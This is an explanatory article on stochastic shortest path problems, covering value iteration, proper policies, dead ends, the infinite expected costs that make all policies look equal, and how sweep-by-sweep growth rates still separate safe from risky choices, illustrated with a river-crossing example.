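# Why value iteration fails when expected costs are infinite, and how the failure is repaired

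## What is a stochastic shortest path problem, and how does value iteration solve it?

A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) is the planning problem of reaching a goal at the least expected cost when actions have partly random outcomes. It generalises the ordinary shortest path problem, which a route planner solves, by letting each action lead to one of several places with known probabilities. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, list uses that range from driving a vehicle over unfamiliar terrain to steering a flexible needle through human tissue. Value iteration, one of the oldest methods for solving SSPs, starts with a guess at the cost of reaching the goal from every place and repeatedly corrects these guesses.

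The stochastic shortest path problem began in 1962, when Eaton and Zadeh asked how to minimize the expected time to intercept a target that moves randomly among finitely many positions. They treated the pursuer's and target's positions together as a single state, which turned the moving target into a fixed destination. Derman later called it the "first passage problem", and Whittle called it "transient programming". The present name comes from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991).

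### States, actions and costs

An SSP has a finite set of states, which are the situations that can arise, and a finite set of actions in each state. Taking action a in state x costs c(x, a), and the process then moves to state y with probability p(y | x, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so an SSP is a kind of Markov decision process, the general model of step-by-step decisions under chance. One state is the goal, and a process that reaches it stays there and incurs no further cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allow negative costs in other states, but in most planning problems every step has a positive cost, such as time, fuel or money.

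A policy is a rule that gives one action for each state. A planner could also use a rule that chooses actions at random or based on the whole history of the run. Guillot and Stauffer prove that some policy is optimal even when compared with these rules, as long as every state has some path to the goal and no cycle has negative cost.

Under a fixed policy, runs from the same starting state x can pass through different states and have different total costs, because the transitions are random. The expected cost is the average of these totals, weighted by probability. Some runs may never end, so the exact definition takes the expected cost of the first N steps and lets N grow. If costs are never negative, this expected cost never falls as N grows. It either approaches a finite number, which is J(x), the policy's expected total cost from x, or grows without limit, in which case J(x) is infinite.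 J*(x) is the least expected total cost that any policy achieves from x.

Many models of decisions over time include a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks the cost of each step relative to the step before. With a factor of 0.5, an endless series of costs of 1 adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, so no total can be infinite. SSPs have no discount factor, because a minute lost late in a journey is as long as a minute lost early, and because discounting can make it optimal never to arrive. With a factor of 0.5, a loop that costs 2 a step has a total cost of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, so driving in circles forever costs less than taking a direct road that costs 5. IISc's lecture slides *Infinite Horizon Total Cost MDPs* contain a small road network in which the same discount factor always makes it optimal to go round a loop one more time.

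Without a discount, the total cost is certain to stop growing only once the process reaches the goal. Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) state formally in *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* that an undiscounted objective needs an absorbing end state to be well defined. Discounted problems are a special case of the SSP. A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect on expected cost as a 0.1 chance, after every action, that the process jumps to the goal, so every policy eventually finishes. The slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming* describe SSPs as a "soft boundary" between the easy discounted problems and the hard undiscounted ones.

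### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Suppose that somebody already knew J* for every state. Choosing an action in state x would then be simple: for each action, add its immediate cost to the expected value of J* at the next state, and take the action with the smallest sum. That smallest sum must itself equal J*(x), since no plan can beat the best first action followed by the best continuation. This gives the Bellman equation, which holds for every state other than the goal:

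J*(x) = min over actions a of [ c(x, a) + Σ p(y | x, a) · J*(y) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states y, and J* at the goal is 0.

J* appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, so evaluating the right-hand side requires values that aren't yet known. Value iteration starts with a guess for every state, often 0, and uses the current values to compute the right-hand side. Replacing one state's value with the result is called a Bellman backup, and one round of backups over all states is called a sweep. Sweeps repeat until the values have almost stopped changing. The planner's policy is then to take, in each state, the action that attains the minimum.

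The smallest example with any chance in it is a "retry" state with a single action. Each try costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5; otherwise nothing changes. If the current value is V, a backup replaces it by 1 + 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · V. Starting from 0, the sweeps produce

0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, …

and each sweep halves the remaining distance to 2. After ten sweeps the value is about 1.998. The limit is correct, because 2 is the only finite number that satisfies J = 1 + 0.5 · J. It is also the average number of times one has to toss a fair coin to see the first head.

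Bertsekas (2019) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* that the value after k sweeps from 0 is the least expected cost of a problem that stops after k steps, with no charge for whatever remains unfinished. With two steps allowed, the expected cost is 1.5, because the first try always costs 1 and the second, which also costs 1, happens half the time. Value iteration therefore solves a series of finite problems, each one step longer than the last, and relies on their answers converging, here to 2.

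The retry state has only one action, so the minimum in the Bellman equation is taken over a single option. The IISc slides give an example with a choice. A driver goes from node 1 to node 2 to node 3, at a cost of 1 per link. The last link, from node 3 to the destination, costs 1 with probability 0.1 and 101 with probability 0.9, and the driver learns which only on reaching node 3. The driver can then take the link or return to node 1 at a cost of 1 and try again, with the last link's cost redrawn on each visit to node 3. The state therefore has to include that cost as well as the node. Always taking the last link has an expected total cost of 2 + 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 101 = 93. Returning to node 1 until the last link costs 1 takes ten laps on average, because each lap succeeds with probability 0.1. Each lap costs 3, so the expected total cost is 30.

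The second policy agrees with the Bellman equation. At node 3, when the high price is showing, the driver turns back because the expected cost of doing so is 1 + 30 = 31, compared with 101 for the alternative. No fixed number of laps is certain to be enough, but the expected cost is finite and small.

### Proper policies and dead ends

A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. A proper policy can still take a long time to reach the goal. The driver above may go round fifty times, but the probability of going round forever is zero.

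Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, define a proper policy by an equivalent test that is easier to check. Let n be the number of states other than the goal. A policy is proper if, from each of these states, it has a positive probability of reaching the goal within n steps. This is enough because the largest probability, over all starting states, of not reaching the goal within n steps is then some number ρ less than 1. The probability of not reaching it is at most ρ² after 2n steps, ρ³ after 3n steps, and so on, so it tends to 0.

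The same reasoning shows that the expected cost of a proper policy is always finite. On average, a run begins at most 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ) blocks of n steps, so it lasts at most n/(1 − ρ) steps. For the retry state, n is 1 and ρ is 0.5, so the bound is 2 steps.

Under an improper policy, by contrast, a run from at least one state has a positive probability of never ending. If every step outside the goal has a positive cost, a run that never ends has infinite cost, so the expected cost from that state is also infinite. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis based their convergence theorem for value iteration on this difference between proper and improper policies, and the theorem requires that at least one proper policy exist.

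Requiring a policy to reach the goal from every state can be stricter than necessary when the starting state s is known. An inescapable pit that no sensible route from s goes near may not matter to the planner, but it leaves the problem without a proper policy. A weaker requirement is that the policy be "proper from s", meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1 from s and may do anything elsewhere. Guillot and Stauffer call such a policy "s-proper", while *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026), a robotics paper, calls it simply "proper".

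Where no policy is certain to succeed, the natural thing to ask is how likely success can be made. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a policy's goal probability by adding up the chances that a run first reaches the goal at step 1, at step 2, and so on. P*(x) is the highest goal probability that any policy achieves from x. It sorts the states as follows:

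- A dead end has P* equal to 0. No policy can reach the goal from it.
- A risky state has P* strictly between 0 and 1. Success is possible, but nobody can guarantee it.
- A safe state has P* equal to 1.

This classification does not depend on the costs or on the policy in use. A bad policy can fail to reach the goal even from a safe state, and no policy can reach it from a dead end.

### The crossing example

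A hiker stands on a river bank, s, and wants to reach the far bank, g. The careful crossing, by a distant bridge, has a high cost but nearly always works. The hasty crossing, straight through the water, has a low cost but usually strands the hiker on a rock, d, with no way off and a cost of 1 for every step spent there.

| State | Action | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | careful | 10 | g with probability 0.99, d with probability 0.01 |
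| s | hasty | 1 | g with probability 0.10, d with probability 0.90 |
| d | stay | 1 | d, for ever |
| g | stay | 0 | g, for ever |

The far bank is the goal, the rock is a dead end, and s is a risky state with P* equal to 0.99. Only s has a choice of actions, so there are two policies, and both are improper. Kolobov and colleagues describe a similar real-life choice. Someone with a ticket for a concert in another city can hire a business jet, which is very expensive but almost certain to arrive on time, or take a cheap flight with a connection that may well fail.

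Careful is the better policy for the hiker because, for 9 extra units of cost, it cuts the chance of sitting on the rock for ever from 90 per cent to 1 per cent. Yet both policies have infinite expected cost. From d, the hiker incurs a cost of 1 at every step for ever, so J(d) is infinite under either policy. From s, careful costs 10 + 0.99 · 0 + 0.01 · ∞, and hasty costs 1 + 0.10 · 0 + 0.90 · ∞. Both sums are infinite, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. J*(s), the smaller of the two, is therefore infinite as well, and both actions attain it. Expected cost is the only standard that an SSP provides for comparing policies, so careful and hasty count as equally good.

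## How does one dead end make the values of other states infinite?

In the crossing example, the infinite cost of the rock d makes the value of the bank s infinite too, although a hiker who crosses carefully gets over 99 times in 100. This is because expected cost is an average over all runs, including the failed ones. Under any policy,

expected cost = P(success) · (expected cost given success) + P(failure) · (expected cost given failure)

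This is the law of total expectation. The expected cost given success, or conditional cost, is the average over only the runs that reach the goal. For the careful crossing it is 10, so the total expected cost is 0.99 · 10 + 0.01 · ∞, which is infinite. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) states the general rule that the total expected cost is infinite if a run has any positive probability of ending in a set of non-goal states where even the least cost is infinite.

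The size of the failure probability makes no difference. If the bridge failed only once in a million crossings, failed runs would add N/1,000,000 to the average cost over the first N steps on the rock, or 1,000 after a billion steps. With a failure probability of 0.9, they would add the same amount after about 1,100 steps. Both averages grow without bound as N increases, and J is the limit, so J is infinite in both cases.

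### How infinity moves backwards

Bellman backups carry an infinite value back one state at a time. Consider three states, x1, x2 and x3, each with a single action that costs 1 and nearly always leads straight to the goal. With probability one in a million, the action instead leads from x1 to a dead end d, from x2 to x1, and from x3 to x2. Suppose the value of d starts at infinity, the other values start at 0, and each sweep uses the values from the previous sweep.

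| Sweep | d | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 1.000001 |
| 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

A run from x3 ends in d with probability 10^-18. Before the last sweep, the value of x3 is 1.000001, very close to the cost of nearly every run. That sweep then changes the value to infinity.

If the planner also starts d at 0, no sweep produces an infinite value. The value of d goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, growing without bound, as Kolobov and colleagues describe. The values of the other three states eventually grow too, and all four tend to infinity as the number of sweeps increases.

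Each state in the chain has only one action, but where a state has several, the minimum in the Bellman equation can stop infinite values from spreading. Suppose the hiker at s could also hire a guide, who charges 30 and always gets hikers across. The backup at s becomes the minimum of ∞, ∞ and 30, so J*(s) is 30 even though the dead end is still in the problem. Backups at states that lead to s then use this finite value.

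A state's value can be infinite even if one of its actions avoids the dead end. Consider a state y where the hiker can wait, at a cost of 1, or jump, with an even chance of reaching the goal or d. Waiting never leads to d, so each backup at y gives a finite number, 1 more than the last. Yet J*(y) is infinite, because the hiker never reaches the goal by waiting and may land in d by jumping. To tell whether J* is finite, a planner has to check whether some policy both avoids the dead ends and reaches the goal.

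### When J* is finite

If there are finitely many states and actions, and every action outside the goal has a positive cost, then J*(s) is finite exactly when P*(s) = 1.

Suppose first that P*(s) is less than 1. Let c be the smallest cost of any action outside the goal. Under any policy, a run from s fails with probability at least 1 − P*(s), and a failing run incurs a cost of at least c at every step. The expected cost of the first N steps is therefore at least (1 − P*(s)) · c · N, which grows without limit as N increases. Since this holds for every policy, J*(s) is infinite.

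Suppose that P*(s) = 1. Because there are only finitely many stationary policies, one of them reaches the goal from s with probability 1. It must do the same from every state it can visit after starting at s, since otherwise some runs from s would fail. Within this set of states the policy is proper, so its expected number of steps is finite, as the previous section showed. Multiplying that number by the largest cost of a single step gives a finite upper bound on J(s), and therefore on J*(s), which is no larger than J(s).

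The first half of the proof requires c > 0. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) usually assumes a positive minimum cost because every improper policy then has infinite cost from at least one state. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) instead directly assumes that a policy has infinite expected cost from any state where it may miss the goal. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) mainly defines cost as infinite for every run that misses the goal, even if its steps cost nothing.

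In a finite problem of this kind, every infinite value of J* is due to a dead end. If there were no dead ends, every state would have a path of positive probability to the goal. A policy that always takes the first action on a shortest such path would have a positive chance of reaching the goal within n steps from any state. This is Bertsekas and Yu's test for a proper policy, so J* would be finite everywhere.

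In a version of the crossing example without the guide, a boat calls at the rock with probability q at each step and takes the hiker to the far bank. The wait lasts 1/q steps on average, so J(d) = 1/q. This is finite for any positive q, however small, and J(d) is infinite only if the boat never comes (q = 0).

| Chance of a boat per step | J(d) | J(s), careful | J(s), hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 901 |
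| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,010 | 900,001 |
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

With any boat at all, however rare, P*(s) is 1 and the two crossings have different finite costs.

### Arithmetic with infinity

A backup with infinite values also needs a rule for 0 · ∞, which arises whenever an action cannot lead to a dead end. The guide never leaves anyone on the rock, so the full backup for the guided crossing is 30 + 1 · 0 + 0 · ∞.

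The last product must count as 0 because an outcome that cannot happen should add nothing to an average. Value iteration from 0 gives the same answer, because after k sweeps the value of the rock is k, and 0 · k is 0 for every k, so the limit is 0. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) adopt this rule explicitly in *J-P*. Chatterjee and colleagues avoid the product by summing only over next states with positive probability.

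Computer hardware follows a different rule. The standard for floating-point arithmetic, the usual way of storing fractions and very large numbers, also covers exceptional cases (IEEE, 2019). Multiplying infinity by 0 gives an error value called NaN, short for "Not-a-Number" (University of Alaska Fairbanks, *Special Floating-Point Values and Performance*). Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, and NaN never counts as smaller than another number.

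This can make a program miss the one safe action. Suppose the program stores the transition probabilities in a full table, zeros included, and multiplies them by the current values after the rock's value has been set to infinity. The cost of the guided crossing then comes out as NaN. If the program finds the minimum by checking whether each action's cost is below the best so far, it skips the guided crossing and reports an infinite cost for a state whose true value is 30. Leaving out the zero-probability terms prevents the error.

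Sweeps that start from 0 don't produce an infinite value on a computer either. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, a value that rises by 1 each sweep gets stuck at 16,777,216 because the format can't represent the next whole number. A program that stops when the values no longer change would treat that number as the cost of the rock.

### Infinity as a false solution

The retry state in the previous section has the Bellman equation J = 1 + 0.5 · J, whose only finite solution is 2. Infinity also satisfies the equation, because 1 + 0.5 · ∞ = ∞. Chatterjee and colleagues use the same example, with an arbitrary cost per try, to show that a solution of the Bellman equation can be infinite where the true cost is finite.

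Value iteration that starts at infinity therefore stays there. Each sweep halves the distance to 2, and half of an infinite distance is still infinite. From any finite starting value, however large, the sweeps converge to 2. Starting from 1,000,000, they give 500,001, then 250,001.5, and after forty sweeps the value is within a millionth of 2.

The Bellman equation can have several solutions, and the true costs are the smallest one, as *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) explains. For nonnegative costs, Bertsekas (2017) states in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that the true costs, J*, are the smallest solution with values between 0 and infinity, with infinity allowed. If each state has finitely many actions, value iteration converges to J* from any starting values between 0 and J*, so zero is always a safe start. From zero, the retry state's value rises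 to 2 and the rock's value rises without limit, as they should.

Starting at infinity can still work in some problems. If every state except the goal starts at infinity, the value after k sweeps is the least expected cost among plans that are certain to finish within k steps. The driver in the previous section has such a plan because he can take the last link whatever it costs. The value at node 1 drops from infinity to 93 on the third sweep, and later sweeps lower it towards the correct 30. The retry state has no such plan, since any fixed number of tries can fail, so its value stays infinite.

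An expected cost averages over all possible next states, so it stays infinite as long as any one of them has an infinite value. Ordinary route planners often mark places they have not yet reached as infinitely far away, which is harmless because each road leads to one known place. Starting from infinity is also harmless when a program only counts the fewest steps in which the goal could possibly be reached, because that count depends only on the nearest next state and becomes finite once any next state has a finite distance. Chatterjee and colleagues compute such distances this way, and the process finishes after finitely many sweeps.

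Marking unknown states as infinite can therefore leave safe states with infinite values. Suppose a planner maps a large problem bit by bit and assigns infinity to the retry state before exploring it. At the next sweep, any state whose actions all have some chance of leading there also becomes infinite, and the infinite values spread backwards just as they would from a real dead end. Exploring the retry state later does not correct these values, because its own backup still returns infinity.

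Chatterjee and colleagues had to address this problem because they wanted certificates, which are short proofs that a program can use to check computed costs. To show that a claimed value is not too high, they check that a backup does not lower it. For the retry state, let z be the amount by which the claim exceeds the true value of 2. The check then requires z ≤ 0.5 · z. No positive finite z satisfies this, but an infinite z does. They therefore accept an infinite value only with separate evidence that no policy reaches the goal with probability 1. This evidence comes from the graph of possible moves and does not use costs.

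### Infinite values without dead ends

The equivalence between a finite J* and P* = 1 can fail when there are infinitely many states. The standard example is the symmetric random walk, which George Pólya studied in 1921, as *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023) notes. A walker starts at a positive integer, and the goal is 0. Each step costs 1 and moves the walker up or down by one with equal probability.

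The walker reaches the goal with probability 1. Let p be the probability of ever getting from position 1 to 0. Half the time, the first step goes directly to 0. Otherwise, the walker moves to 2 and has to come down one place twice, with probability p each time. So p = 0.5 + 0.5 · p², which rearranges to (p − 1)² = 0, and p must be 1. The walker also reaches the goal with probability 1 from any higher position, because it comes down each place along the way with probability 1.

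Let h be the expected number of steps from 1 to 0. From position 2, the expected number of steps to 0 is 2h, again because the walker has to get from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0. This gives h = 1 + 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 2h, or h = 1 + h. No finite number satisfies this equation, so h is infinite. Every state is safe and none is a dead end, yet every state except the goal has infinite expected cost.

The example is well known in the study of randomised computer programs, where reaching the goal means that the program stops. Winkler and Kovács (2025), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination of Polynomial Random Walks*, describe it as a prominent case of a program that stops with probability 1 but not in finite expected time. *Disproving (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Term Rewriting via Random Walks* (2026) gives a theorem that also covers walks with larger steps. If the average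 step is zero and the walker can move, arrival is certain but takes infinite expected time. If the average step is towards the goal, arrival is certain and the expected time is finite. If it is away from the goal, arrival is not certain and the expected time is infinite.

When the walker moves one place at a time, a slight bias can determine whether the expected time to reach the goal is finite. If the walker moves down with probability 0.51, the expected time from position 1 is 1/(0.51 − 0.49) = 50 steps. At 0.501 it is 500 steps, and at 0.5 it is infinite. If the probability of moving down is only 0.49, the walker reaches the goal from position 1 with probability 0.49/0.51, or about 96 per cent. In the other 4 per cent of runs, the walker never reaches the goal, although it could still do so from every position it visits.

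The proof for finite problems fails here because it relies on a fixed number of steps n within which a run from any state has some chance of finishing. No such n exists for the symmetric walk, since a walker at position 1,000,000 needs at least a million steps and there is always a position further out. In a finite problem, the chance that a proper policy is still running shrinks by at least a constant factor every n steps. For the symmetric walk, it shrinks much more slowly. About 8 per cent of walkers from position 1 are still going after 100 steps, and about 0.8 per cent after 10,000. These long runs are common enough to make the average run length infinite.

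For problems with infinitely many states, Bertsekas therefore defines a proper policy more strictly. The policy must have a finite expected cost and reach the goal in a finite expected number of steps. The symmetric walk does not meet this definition.

The expected time becomes finite again if the walk has a highest position M, from which the walker always steps back down. There are then only finitely many states, and a walker who starts at position 1, one place from the goal, needs 2M − 1 steps on average. If M is a million, that is 1,999,999 steps.

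## Why do all policies then look equivalent, and what do the sweeps still show?

At the river bank, the careful and hasty crossings both have infinite value, so value iteration has no basis for choosing between them. The result then depends on how the program is written. If it keeps the first action that attains the minimum, it returns whichever crossing is listed first, but if it starts with a best value of infinity and accepts only lower values, it returns no action.

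The tie also includes much worse plans than the hasty crossing. A hiker who sits on the bank forever, at a cost of 1 a step, never reaches g and has an infinite expected cost. A hiker who pays 10,000 for the bridge instead of 10 also has an infinite expected cost. An infinite value therefore doesn't show what an attempt costs or how likely it is to succeed.

Kolobov and colleagues give the example of an expedition to the top of Mount Everest. Every plan carries some risk of death, and the climbers assign an infinite cost to dying, so every plan has infinite expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues call the cost criterion "uninformative" here. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) has a smaller example, in which one action reaches the goal with probability 1/2, another with probability 3/4, and every failed attempt ends in a dead end. The second action is better, but an SSP cannot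 express the 3/4 because it requires a policy that is certain to succeed.

### Risky states tie with dead ends

The infinite values also affect decisions made before the river. Suppose the path forks upstream, with one branch leading to the bank s and the other to the rock d, and each branch costs 1. The hiker can get across from the bank with probability 0.99 but can never get across from the rock. J* is infinite at both, so the backup at the fork compares 1 + ∞ with 1 + ∞, and a planner may send the hiker to the rock.

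Some software for checking probabilistic systems creates this tie before the first sweep. The method in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) assigns an infinite value to every state from which the process is not certain to reach the target. Infinity is the correct expected cost, but it doesn't help someone choose a branch at the fork, because a branch with a 99 per cent chance of reaching the target gets the same value as a branch with no chance.

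### The ranking at each sweep

The sweeps do distinguish the two crossings if all values start at 0. After k sweeps the rock's value is k, so the next sweep sets the bank's value to the smaller of 10 + 0.01k and 1 + 0.9k.

| Value of d (k) | Careful: 10 + 0.01k | Hasty: 1 + 0.9k | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 1.0 | hasty |
| 5 | 10.05 | 5.5 | hasty |
| 10 | 10.10 | 10.0 | hasty |
| 11 | 10.11 | 10.9 | careful |
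| 100 | 11.00 | 91.0 | careful |
| 1,000 | 20.00 | 901.0 | careful |
| 100,000 | 1,010.00 | 90,001.0 | careful |

Hasty has the lower cost at first because the early sweeps count only a few steps, so a hiker on the rock accumulates little cost. The hasty crossing saves 9 immediately but then costs an average of 0.89 more for every further step, so the saving is gone after 9/0.89, or about 10.1, steps.

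From k = 11 onwards, careful is always lower, and its lead grows by 0.89 with each sweep, reaching 80 at k = 100 and 881 at k = 1,000. The ranking disappears only in the limit, where both numbers are infinite and ∞ − ∞ is undefined.

The same sweeps separate the bank from the rock. Both have the value 1 after one sweep. After two, the bank is at 1.9 and the rock at 2, and after a thousand, the bank is at 19.99 and the rock at 1,000. The backup at the fork therefore selects the branch to the bank from the third sweep on. If that branch cost 50 instead of 1, the backup would not select it until the rock's value had reached 60.

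The better action costs more but slows the growth in each sweep. Dividing its extra cost by the amount it slows the growth gives the approximate number of sweeps before value iteration switches to it. If two crossings failed with probabilities 0.010 and 0.011, and the safer one cost 9 more, the switch would take about 9/0.001 = 9,000 sweeps.

### Growth rates and average cost

A policy's long-run average cost is its expected cost over the first N steps, divided by N, in the limit as N grows. The careful policy's expected cost over N steps is 9.99 + 0.01N, and the hasty policy's is 0.1 + 0.9N. When these are divided by N, the fixed parts shrink to zero as N grows, leaving averages of 0.01 and 0.9.

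Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017), in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, recall a theorem that makes this link general. If value iteration starts from 0, the value of a state after n sweeps, divided by n, tends to the best long-run average that any policy achieves from that state. The theorem is stated for rewards, but it also holds for costs, with the minimum in place of the maximum. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, show that the error after k sweeps is at most a constant divided by k. The error at the bank is 9.99/k once careful gives the lowest cost. After 1,000 sweeps the estimate is 0.01999, about twice the true 0.01, and reaching 0.01001 takes a million sweeps.

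The best average in the crossing example depends on where the hiker starts. It is 0.01 from the bank, 1 from the rock and 0 from the far side. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) describes this dependence as one reason such problems are hard to analyse, since a single Bellman equation is no longer enough. One equation is needed for the growth rates and another for the fixed parts. As *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains, actions are compared first by growth rate, and immediate rewards and fixed parts are used only to decide among those with the best growth rate. Careful is therefore preferred for its better growth rate, even though its fixed part of 9.99 is far above hasty's 0.1.

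The second comparison matters for the hiker who pays 10,000 for the bridge. The expensive bridge and the cheap one fail equally often, so both have the same average cost of 0.01, and the average alone doesn't distinguish them. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (2017) reports the standard criticism that the average criterion ignores any improvement confined to a finite number of periods. The sweeps preserve the difference, since the expensive bridge comes out 9,990 higher at every one.

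An alternative is to compare running totals directly. One policy overtakes another if its total becomes lower at some step and stays lower from then on. Careful overtakes hasty at step 12, and the cheap bridge overtakes the dear one at step 1. But sometimes neither policy overtakes the other. Suppose one dead end costs 1 at every step and another costs 2, 0, 0 and 2 in rotation. Their running totals begin 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 2, 2, 4, and neither total ever stays lower. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* accordingly describes the average criterion as unselective and the overtaking criterion as overselective. A compromise is to compare the averages of the running totals, which makes these two dead ends equal.

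### Why the sweeps never stop

A program that stopped at k = 11 would return careful, which stays ahead from then on, but the program cannot detect that the ranking has settled. According to *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), programs typically stop when values from two successive sweeps differ by less than a chosen tolerance. The rock's value rises by 1 at every sweep, so this test never succeeds if it covers all states and the tolerance is below 1.

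Kolobov and colleagues point out that value iteration over all states also fails to converge when the hiker can avoid the rock completely, because the rock is still one of the states. A program would have to detect that some values are diverging, and in 2012 Kolobov and colleagues knew of no way to do this.

Stopping at steady growth instead of no growth also fails in the crossing example. Ashok and colleagues describe such a test, which is valid when every state has the same best average. The program stops when the largest and smallest changes in a sweep are nearly equal, and those changes are then close to the true average. In the crossing example, the changes settle at 0.01 for the bank, 1 for the rock and 0 for the goal, so the gap between the largest and the smallest stays at 1.

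Martin Puterman conjectured in a textbook a weaker test for the general case, which stops when this gap no longer shrinks. Ashok and colleagues conjectured a variant that stops when each state's change is the same as in the previous sweep. They then refuted both with a two-state problem in which the best average from either state is α. The first two sweeps each add 0.9α to one state's estimate and α to the other's, so both tests are met, but the first state's estimate is too low by 0.1α. Increasing α makes this error arbitrarily large.

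The crossing example defeats both tests as well.

| Sweep | Value of s | Change at s | Change at d | Action at s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | hasty |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 1 | hasty |
| 3 | 2.80 | 0.90 | 1 | hasty |
| 11 | 10.00 | 0.90 | 1 | hasty |
| 12 | 10.11 | 0.11 | 1 | careful |
| 13 | 10.12 | 0.01 | 1 | careful |
| 14 | 10.13 | 0.01 | 1 | careful |

By the third sweep, the changes have repeated exactly, and a program that stops there returns hasty with a growth rate of 0.9. The changes remain the same for eight more sweeps before the switch to careful, and nothing in those first eleven sweeps indicates that the switch is coming.

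The changes from one sweep to the next sometimes never settle. At the dead end that costs 2, 0, 0 and 2 in rotation, they repeat that rotation forever, although the average is 1. Ashok and colleagues note that a standard transformation removes such cycles by giving the process a chance of staying in its current state at each step and adjusting the rewards to match. Lee and Ryu cite a classical result that, if no optimal policy has such a cycle, the changes converge to the best averages and the policies that value iteration returns become optimal for the average. The totals divided by k converge even without this condition, but this does not guarantee a good policy, as *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) also notes.

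### What the growth rate measures

In a finite problem, every run eventually stays for good either in the goal or in a trap, a set of non-goal states in which some policy can remain for ever. The rock is a trap with one state. Ashok and colleagues use an equation that, put in terms of costs, reads:

growth rate = sum over traps of (probability of ending in the trap) · (average cost per step there)

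They use this equation to build a method with a reliable stopping test. It first computes the average inside each trap, where all states share one average and the simple test is valid, and then computes the probability of ending in each trap. The average inside a trap needs little precision if a run is unlikely to end there. For example, if at most 1 in 1,000 runs end in a trap and the average inside can't exceed 20, the trap contributes at most 0.02.

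The equation also shows why the sweeps rank careful above hasty. Failing on either crossing leads to the same rock, which costs 1 a step, so each crossing's growth rate equals its failure probability. Suppose instead that a hiker who falls from the bridge lands on a ledge that costs 100 a step, while a failed hasty crossing still leads to the rock. The comparison becomes 10 + 0.01 · 100k, or 10 + k, for careful against 1 + 0.9k for hasty.

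| k | Careful: 10 + k | Hasty: 1 + 0.9k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 901 |
| 100,000 | 100,010 | 90,001 |

Hasty now has the lower cost at every sweep, and its lead grows forever, although it still fails 90 times in 100 and careful fails only once. The growth rate is the cost of failure per step, averaged over all runs, and the ledge costs enough per step to outweigh its rarity. The two policies break even when the ledge costs 90 a step.

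Whether hasty is then the wrong choice depends on what the costs represent. If a hiker on the ledge really does incur a cost of 100 per step forever, hasty has the lower average cost. But a modeler often has no strong reason to give a dead end one cost per step rather than another. J* is infinite either way, but the number can change which policy a planner chooses if it compares policies by their growth rates.

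Changing the costs turns the growth rate into a failure probability. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) proves that the probability of never reaching the goal equals the long-run average cost when every non-goal state has cost 1 and the goal has cost 0. With these costs, the total for careful grows at 0.01 per step and the total for hasty at 0.9, regardless of the ledge's original cost. The planner then has the failure probabilities, but the new costs no longer reflect the original costs of the two crossings.

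Discounting causes a similar problem. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) warns that a discount factor makes the totals finite but still counts the costs of failed runs, so the resulting policy may not be the safest. With a discount factor γ, staying on the rock forever from the next step costs γ/(1 − γ). In the original example, hasty therefore has the lower cost when γ is below about 0.91, and careful has the lower cost above that. A low factor has much the same effect as stopping after a few sweeps. With the ledge, hasty has the lower cost for every factor. At γ = 0.99, for example, careful costs 109 and hasty costs 90.1.

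### A safe detour that appears late

The sweeps can be misleading even when a safe policy exists. Suppose the rock costs 1 a step, as it did originally, and the hiker has a third action at the bank, a detour that costs 20 and always reaches the goal. Only the detour has a finite expected cost, so J*(s) is 20. Each sweep now sets the value of the bank to the smallest of 10 + 0.01k, 1 + 0.9k and 20.

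| k | Careful | Hasty | Detour | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.10 | 10.0 | 20 | hasty |
| 11 | 10.11 | 10.9 | 20 | careful |
| 100 | 11.00 | 91.0 | 20 | careful |
| 999 | 19.99 | 900.1 | 20 | careful |
| 1,000 | 20.00 | 901.0 | 20 | careful and detour |
| 1,001 | 20.01 | 901.9 | 20 | detour |

Value iteration eventually gets the right answer. The value of the rock keeps growing until both actions that risk it look worse than the detour, and the value of the bank then stays at 20. As Kolobov and colleagues describe, this is how the policy comes to exclude dead ends that the hiker can avoid.

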